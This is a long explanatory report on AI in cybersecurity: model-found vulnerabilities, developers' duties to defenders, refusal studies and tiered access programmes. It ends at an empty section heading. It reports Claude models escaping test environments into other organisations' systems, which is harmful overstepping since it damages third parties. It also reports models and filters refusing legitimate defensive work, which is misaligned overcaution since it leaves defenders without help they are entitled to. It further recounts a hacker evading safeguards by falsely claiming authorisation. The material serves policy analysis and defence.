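# How frontier AI developers support cyber defenders and security researchers

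## What do cyber defenders and security researchers do, and where does AI come in?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against theft, damage and disruption. The people who do this work, called defenders, include a hospital's security team and the volunteer who maintains free software the hospital runs. Security researchers look for flaws in software to report them. Since the spring of 2026, both groups have had to deal with AI models that find and exploit such flaws better than almost any human expert. Frontier AI developers, or developers for short, are the companies that train the most capable general models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

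The US standards agency NIST divides a defender's job into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that AI can help with all six, though it also found that the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a method that uses it. Some vulnerabilities stay hidden for decades. In early 2026 Anthropic used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls and has a reputation for tight security. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

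The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to send each other data in numbered pieces. A receiving machine can report which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD did not check those reports strictly enough, so an invalid one could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, who are responsible for the project. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are often unpaid. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline is called coordinated disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, tracked down the fix, which is dated 25 March 2026. It adds one check that skips any report referring to data from before the oldest piece still awaiting confirmation. The surrounding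 code is about as old as the flaw. Anthropic announced the discovery on 7 April, about two weeks after the patch. For flaws that were still unpatched, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

Before a reported flaw is patched, somebody has to decide whether it is real, new and serious. This is called vulnerability triage, and in open-source projects a maintainer usually does it. Many companies also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay researchers for valid reports, and have staff to judge what comes in, while volunteer maintainers do this in their spare time. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, who had found the early AI-written reports so bad that they were "kind of funny", until good ones began to arrive around the start of March 2026. Daniel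 Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, was by then spending hours a day on reports, many of them "really good".

A patch protects only the machines on which someone has installed it, as a 2024 attack through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, shows. Once a vulnerability is public, it normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international catalogue, and a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10. The GeoServer flaw, CVE-2024-36401, let strangers run their own commands on the server, and CyberMaterial (2025) gives its score as 9.8. It became public on 30 June 2024, with a patch already available. Several researchers then put working demonstrations of an exploit online, and on 11 July, eleven days after the flaw became public, attackers used it to enter the network of a US federal agency (Security Affairs, *How threat actors breached a U.S. federal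 civilian agency*). On 15 July, the US government's cyber agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use (Infosecurity Magazine, *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals*). The attackers had by then been inside the network for four days, and they went on to break into a second GeoServer through the same flaw.

### From log entry to response

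The other half of a defender's work is detecting break-ins like this one. Computers keep logs, which are running records of who connected, which programs started and which files they opened. Large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches these records for signs of attack. No team can read every entry, so software compares each one with detection rules, which are written descriptions of suspicious activity, and raises an alert when one matches. A simple rule might match whenever a web server starts a command prompt, which web servers rarely need to do. Elastic, a company that sells such software, recommends writing rules about what a program does, such as accessing stored passwords or connecting to an unusual destination, rather than automatically trusting a program because of the tool that started it.

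Many alerts are false positives, warnings about something harmless. Alert triage is the work of deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which can be closed. The federal agency lost most of its time at this stage. On 15 July its monitoring software detected an attacker's tool called Stowaway on the first GeoServer, but nobody saw the alert, according to the CISA account quoted by Anvilogic, a security company. The attackers moved on to a web server and then a database server. On 31 July, sixteen days after the Stowaway alert, an alert for suspected malware on the database server led staff to disconnect it from the network and begin an investigation with CISA's help, according to the timeline in Particle.news' *CISA Details 2024 Federal Agency Breach Exploited via GeoServer RCE*. CISA concluded that the agency had patched too slowly, had never rehearsed its incident response plan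 and did not review its alerts continuously.

Language models can do some of that reviewing. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the break-in through a pipeline in which a language model separates security signals from "the daily noise", after several signals together pointed to an intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes the breach as both conducted and investigated with AI. One success doesn't show how often such a pipeline misses an attack, but when an intruder takes thousands of steps over a weekend, people would struggle to read the record in time.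 Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has also been trying frontier models on defensive work, and describes the trials in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

### Why one skill serves both sides

Security work is dual use, meaning it is useful for both attack and defence. To learn what an attacker could do to a server, a tester tries to break into it, which is called red teaming when the owner has given permission. The tester uses the same commands as a criminal, so AI models that refuse to help criminals also turn away people doing legitimate work. Shao (2026) explains this problem in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, which reports on a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. A working exploit is useful to defenders too, because it is the best proof a maintainer can get that a reported flaw matters.

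Even patches are dual use, because anyone who reads one can see which lines were wrong. In November 2026, Google announced that an AI framework had turned published patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A patch's release therefore starts a race between attackers and everyone who has yet to install it.

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one opening, while defenders have to find and close many, on machines that other people depend on. A new patch can break the software around it, so careful organisations test it first. A hospital cannot restart its servers whenever it likes, and some old equipment never gets a patch. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker whose AI agent blunders can try again, but a defender's agent may have shut down the payroll system. Dave Chismon,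 a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before anyone else does, and one patch fixes a vulnerability for every user who installs it. The NCSC's chief executive said in a speech that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but added that none of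 the vulnerabilities involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two reports suggest that attackers have so far used AI mostly to exploit known vulnerabilities faster and with less effort. If so, delays in installing patches did more harm in late 2026 than undiscovered vulnerabilities did.

### How AI got this far

Automated hacking predates today's language models. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which had its final in August 2025, used real open-source code instead. Teams built systems around language models to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in the code. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, from the same year, describes using an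 ordinary chatbot model, OpenAI's o3, and no other tools to find a naturally occurring vulnerability in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models from spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

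With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models went from finding flaws to exploiting them reliably. Anthropic had given its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. In several hundred attempts, that model wrote a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched these flaws, so the test measured skill at building exploits, not at finding flaws. Anthropic's most telling example of discovery is a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

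Progress since then has been fast enough that results from the spring look dated. In September 2026 OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of its own risk scale. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains this level as the ability to independently find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, across many well-defended systems. The testing company Irregular tried the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

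OpenAI's next step was a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. In one automated run, it produced and checked patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Shao reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. Anthropic has meanwhile turned to logic bugs, errors in which a program follows its code correctly but the code specifies the wrong behaviour. In *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on 4 December that Anthropic had tried four methods of finding logic bugs and found flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language.

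Breaking into a whole network takes more than one exploit. AISI tests whether models can do it by using cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to find its own way from machine to machine. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168; its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

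Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A well-staffed SOC might have caught the intruder, though the federal agency of 2024, with its unread alerts, very likely would not have. The NCSC responded to the test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

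Attackers will soon have access to comparable models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI found that one such model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this comparison does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview, but a lead of months is short when some organisations take years to replace old software.

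### What a developer can offer

A developer can give defenders access to its strongest models before the public or with fewer blocks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do for vetted users. It can also supply tools and engineers to help use them. OpenAI reports that the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build an automated testing lab in less than a day, a job that would normally take several weeks. A developer can report the flaws its own models find, preferably with a working patch, and share information about attacks that run through its service, which often only it can see. It can give money, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, alongside $100 million in credits for using its model. It can also offer researchers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban those who follow stated rules.

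## What do the developers of cyber-capable models owe defenders?

Under US and EU rules as of December 2026, a developer that offered defenders none of these things would probably not break any law. Whether it would be doing wrong depends on which duty people have in mind. A duty not to make defence harder would rule out letting thieves copy a powerful model or letting a test agent get into someone else's servers. A duty to warn would cover what a developer knows and a defender doesn't, such as a flaw a model has just found in the defender's code. A duty to give positive help would cover model access, engineers and money. Positive help is the hardest to justify, because it uses the developer's resources and has no obvious stopping point.

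### Developers help create the risk

People who knowingly expose others to danger owe them reasonable steps to reduce it. Developers know that criminals can use their models to hack, and they still sell them. If both claims are true, developers owe such steps to the people who get attacked. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology take this view in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), although they want developers to share the responsibility with government and other companies.

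There is good evidence for the second premise. OALABS Research, a security group, obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that he often made only vague requests and left the AI to find the weak points and write the exploit code. Developers have also caused break-ins with no criminal involved. By late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests that went wrong in a similar way.

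No AI company wrote the 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, and software vendors have shipped insecure code for decades, so the vendors should probably pay for the repairs. But AI developers can also be at fault, because they have made such flaws much more dangerous. A paying customer can now spend about a thousand dollars to find a flaw that only a few experts could have found before, after weeks of work.

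A better objection is that rivals would release similar models anyway. Uren judged in June 2026 that routine hacking no longer needed a frontier model, and Ji and Lohn point to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that performed close to the leading American models on cyber work in early research. Anthropic itself estimated that others would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and security site. If so, a developer is responsible for bringing the danger forward by some months, which is less serious than creating it. But every developer can offer the same excuse, and if it clears all of them, nobody is responsible for a danger they produced together. The objection is also a poor reason to withhold help, because defenders need help sooner if capable models are coming regardless.

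This argument strongly supports a duty not to make defence harder, since a developer that leaks a model or loses control of an agent adds danger that no rival would have added in its place. It also supports a duty to warn. It suggests that developers owe positive help only in proportion to the danger they have added, which nobody can yet measure well.

### Developers have the models first

The second argument is that a developer with an unreleased model ought to help defenders because it can prevent serious harm with little sacrifice, and for the moment few others can. In the same way, a passer-by who alone can pull a drowning child from a pond ought to do it, whoever left the gate open. The age of the OpenBSD flaw doesn't weaken this argument, because the duty to help doesn't depend on who is to blame.

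The argument depends on the help working. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. That share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't yet exploiting, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. So early access helped these firms find and fix far more flaws, but the study doesn't show that anybody suffered fewer attacks. Some of the difference between the two groups may also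 have other causes, because Anthropic chose which firms got access and China has different disclosure rules.

Developers' lead over everyone else is also short. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, scored 66.6%. Mosk cites a US government test of building exploits in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the best public model 40.7, also a gap of 16.5 points. If developers owe defenders help because they have the model first, that duty therefore lasts for months and starts again with each big release. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sets out the theory of giving defenders better access than attackers, suggests an industry norm of giving major software makers 90 days to search their own systems with a new tool.

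The strongest objection is that private firms should not choose who gets defended. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), Schneier, a security expert, accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that the largest vendors were sensible early partners. But he objects that a company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, when the people a mistake would harm "never had a say". He also thinks the choice left out people whose knowledge the work needs. Models do best on software like the code they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems, where an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for the models' weakness. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programmes may move to services run by the few companies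 inside them, which would give those companies even more responsibility.

Giving early access to nobody is also a choice, so it would not solve the problem. The objection is about how developers choose, and it is a reason to publish the criteria, allow outside review and give independent researchers access. Anthropic itself wrote in April 2026 that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for this work "in the medium term".

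Developers have their models before anyone else does, which most clearly supports a duty to warn. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a hospital's software has information the hospital needs, and telling the right people takes little effort. In July 2026 Anthropic published two advances in attacking cryptography that its researchers had made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other attacked a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither affected systems in use, so the warning came while it was still easy to act on. Warnings can also arrive too fast. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, says that several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they lacked the people to design fixes. A developer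 that sends more reports than a maintainer can read may breach its duty not to make defence harder, even if it has met its duty to warn.

### Developers' safeguards block honest work

To limit misuse, developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add safeguard classifiers, automatic filters that block or flag requests that look like harmful cyber work. Some of the blocked requests come from defenders. Arguably, a developer that restricts defenders for everyone's safety should make up for what those defenders lose.

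*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 least often, at 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a machine, but none about reading logs. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim of permission, refusals on that set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

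These models are old, and the study tested what they had learned to refuse, so its percentages are little evidence of how the separate filters of late 2026 behave. The problem remains, however. When Anthropic announced new cyber safeguards in April 2026, it acknowledged in a footnote that they would affect legitimate security work and promised a verification programme for affected professionals. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe also worries that when a developer passes cyber questions to a weaker model, start-ups and independent researchers get worse help building defensive tools.

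A defender who gets a refusal can be worse off than before the model existed, because many attackers avoid the same refusals by using an open-weight model or lying. A developer could still answer that nobody has a right to an unrestricted model, but that is less convincing when attackers aren't restricted too. The hacker in Addis Ababa described his break-ins as authorised testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from honest security work by the request alone. The students truthfully said they had permission and got more refusals, while the hacker lied about it and got very few, which suggests that developers should check users' identities outside the conversation.

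So this argument supports a narrow duty to keep mistaken blocks rare and to give honest users a workable way past them. It is not a reason for developers to pay for a hospital's new servers.

### Developers profit from software that others maintain for free

AI developers rely on open-source software, much of which unpaid volunteers maintain, and their models learned to program partly from open-source code. Developers owe these maintainers support, on the common principle that people who benefit from a shared effort should contribute to it.

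The benefit AI developers get from open-source software is the weakest argument for a duty that falls on them in particular, because maintainers gave their work away under licences that require no payment, and banks, phone makers and governments benefit in the same way. The argument is more useful for deciding where help should go. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes open-source software as foundational but short of resources, and recommends that policymakers fund the search for its vulnerabilities. Unlike banks, AI developers also add to maintainers' work by sending them reports and selling tools that other people use to produce more, and they owe maintainers help with the extra work they cause.

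### Is protection the state's task?

Ji and Lohn argue that the government should remain responsible for coordinating national cyber defence and for responding to and recovering from attacks. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but installing the patches is harder, and many urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. Ji and Lohn also note that a company has reason to limit its own liability and bad publicity, which is a different aim from protecting the public. They say that after Washington cut resources at CISA, companies took on work that government should lead. CSIS proposes that the executive branch set priorities, Congress fund the weakest sectors, and a coalition of private companies supply tools and expertise.

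This is a good reason not to ask developers to protect everyone. Their other duties remain, because a state cannot warn people about a flaw that only Anthropic knows of or tune OpenAI's filters. Governments can also get access decisions wrong. On 12 June 2026 Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable model. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because compliance was so complicated, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The government later revoked the controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns countries that another state's export decision could cut off their defenders while attackers keep their tools.

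### What developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly accepted some responsibility, but everything they have promised is voluntary. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing because it expected capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to use the time before that happened. It promised to report publicly what it had learned within 90 days. Of its $4 million in donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

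OpenAI published its action plan the same month. In OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company writes that private innovators have "an important responsibility" to help the United States and its allies meet the threat. The plan has five pillars:

- "Democratizing" cyber defence, mainly through a trusted access programme for vetted users. OpenAI intends to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries.
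- Coordination with government and industry, including faster sharing of information about attackers.
- Security around the models themselves, to prevent theft and leaks.
- Monitoring of how people use the models, with the power to reduce or remove access.
- Help for ordinary users, who already send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

OpenAI's plan covers all of these duties, though OpenAI does not say it owes them to defenders. Securing and monitoring its models keeps OpenAI from making defence harder, sharing information warns defenders, and the other measures actively help them. OpenAI also criticises limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It does not name Anthropic, which had announced Glasswing that month with about 50 organisations. OpenAI says it "intends" or "plans" to meet most of its commitments, but gives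 no budget and few dates.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 firms signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with recommendations for organisations, governments and AI developers. Every organisation should make defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses. Security companies should test their defences continuously against frontier models and give infrastructure operators hands-on help. Governments should fund essential services that lack staff or money, widen trusted access and impose consequences on attackers. Frontier developers should provide responsible access, "significant funding", training and support, make AI agents traceable, and pay for authorised testing, private disclosure and verified fixes.

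The letter's list of ways developers should help is fairly complete, but it would be hard to hold anyone to it because it sets no sums or deadlines for them. The letter does propose measuring progress by counting the organisations protected and checking whether fixes work, but it assigns this to security companies. Its account of the cause is also favourable to the signatories, since it cites old bugs and neglected systems and attributes the growing threat to "models around the world".

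### What the law requires

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closest to an official division of labour, and it puts the obligations on government agencies. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. AI companies can choose whether to take part in the clearinghouse.

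Review before release is voluntary too. The order directs agencies to design a framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model that has advanced cyber capabilities before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, think that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. But that pressure is to show models to the government, not to defenders, and a full 30-day review could delay access for hospitals and software vendors.

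Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Mingyan Liu pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there were no established criteria for trusted partners either, so outsiders could not judge who deserved to be one. Schneier's complaint about private choice therefore applies to the public version as well. The White House also resisted Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos to more US companies, without a statute to back it, according to the commentary *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*.

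On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The last commitment matches the duty not to make defence harder. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and the four layers of control Mascellino describes include no help for outside defenders.

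The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document what the models can do and take steps to reduce systemic risks, as a writer for Just Security explains while arguing that governments should not have to rely on a company's goodwill. These duties concern the danger a model poses, and the Act does not require developers to give defenders access, money or staff. A developer might reduce the risk by giving maintainers early access, or by tightening its filters so much that they block more legitimate requests.

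## Who gets access to the most capable models, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell most of their leading models to anyone, with filters that block much security work. Only users they have vetted get looser filters or access to a more dangerous model. The theory behind this is differential access, which means shaping access to a capability so that defenders gain more than attackers.

*Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches to granting access to AI cyber capabilities. Developers can promote access to low-risk capabilities by releasing them openly and helping defenders adopt them. They can manage access to riskier ones by checking users' identities and controlling what each user may do. For the most dangerous capabilities, they can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders or, in the extreme case, only for governments. Refusing everyone access to even the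 most dangerous capabilities would be a mistake, since attackers have other ways to get them.

Which defenders should get access first depends on how much other people rely on them and whether they can handle a dangerous tool safely. A company that makes a widely used firewall does well on both criteria. A small hospital matters just as much to its patients, but it may have nobody who can supervise an AI agent that writes exploits. In one of the sample schemes in *Asymmetry by Design*, the model's operator avoids this problem by running test attacks for other organisations without giving them access to the model.

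### Why filters block honest work

Safeguard classifiers run separately from the refusals that a model learns in training. With Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, Anthropic began scanning each request for risky cyber content before the model could respond, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

Claude Fable 5 gives the public a model of the same class as Mythos, with dual-use cyber work blocked. To decide what to block, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

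- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and hiding from security software.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), developing exploits and moving from one hacked machine to the next. Anthropic aims to block this too.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
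- Benign use includes reading logs, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works.

The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The classifiers allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A classifier meant to stop criminals can block many more honest requests than criminal ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one security request in a thousand comes from a criminal, and that a classifier blocks 99% of criminal requests and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 criminal ones and 4,995 honest ones, or about 50 honest requests for every criminal one.

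A better classifier would make fewer of these errors but could not avoid them all, because honest and criminal requests can be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch it or from an attacker looking for a way in.

Defenders noticed the new filters quickly. AppSec Santa found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would not discuss a worm that was targeting it. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) described running into the same guardrails that month. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from models across the industry. None of these accounts gives refusal rates that can be compared between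 companies.

Switching off the classifier leaves the model's own refusals in place, and these matter more for advanced work. OpenAI tested its models on requests such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into a chain. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the looser ones OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A defender who needs a working exploit therefore gains almost nothing from looser safeguards and needs a different model.

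### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic started close to the deny-by-default end. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among them, as well as the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These companies make or protect software that many other people run. From June the group had about 200 members.

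Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, but withdrew it within days because of the US export controls. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. The organiser, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic later put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide.

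On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older scheme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the program by acknowledging that the company's public models "block most cyber work". Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The terms below come from the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

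| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, building detections, vulnerability triage and validation | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
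| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established security programme or testing business | The same basic checks, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
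| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, frequent key changes, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

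From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant multi-factor login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Besides a password, members will need a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture, such as a hardware key. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, so a thief who stole one would have the member's access.

Anthropic asks much more of an in-house red team than of a defensive team. The organisation has to show that it takes security seriously, such as with a current ISO 27001 certificate (a common security standard) or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. It must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also supply testers' certificates, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly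 review each application for Specialized Access.

The requirements for independent researchers seeking Defense Access are less clear. Claims Journal, carrying a Reuters report, says eligible researchers have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's published rules, individuals need only prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. If Anthropic follows these rules, researchers without such a record can also get access.

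No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working, are also prohibited. This appears to exclude some legitimate work, such as a tester checking whether a bank's website would survive such an attack at the bank's request. Anthropic warns members to expect some requests to be wrongly blocked even when their tier allows the work. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it turns down can apply again after seven days.

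### OpenAI's programmes

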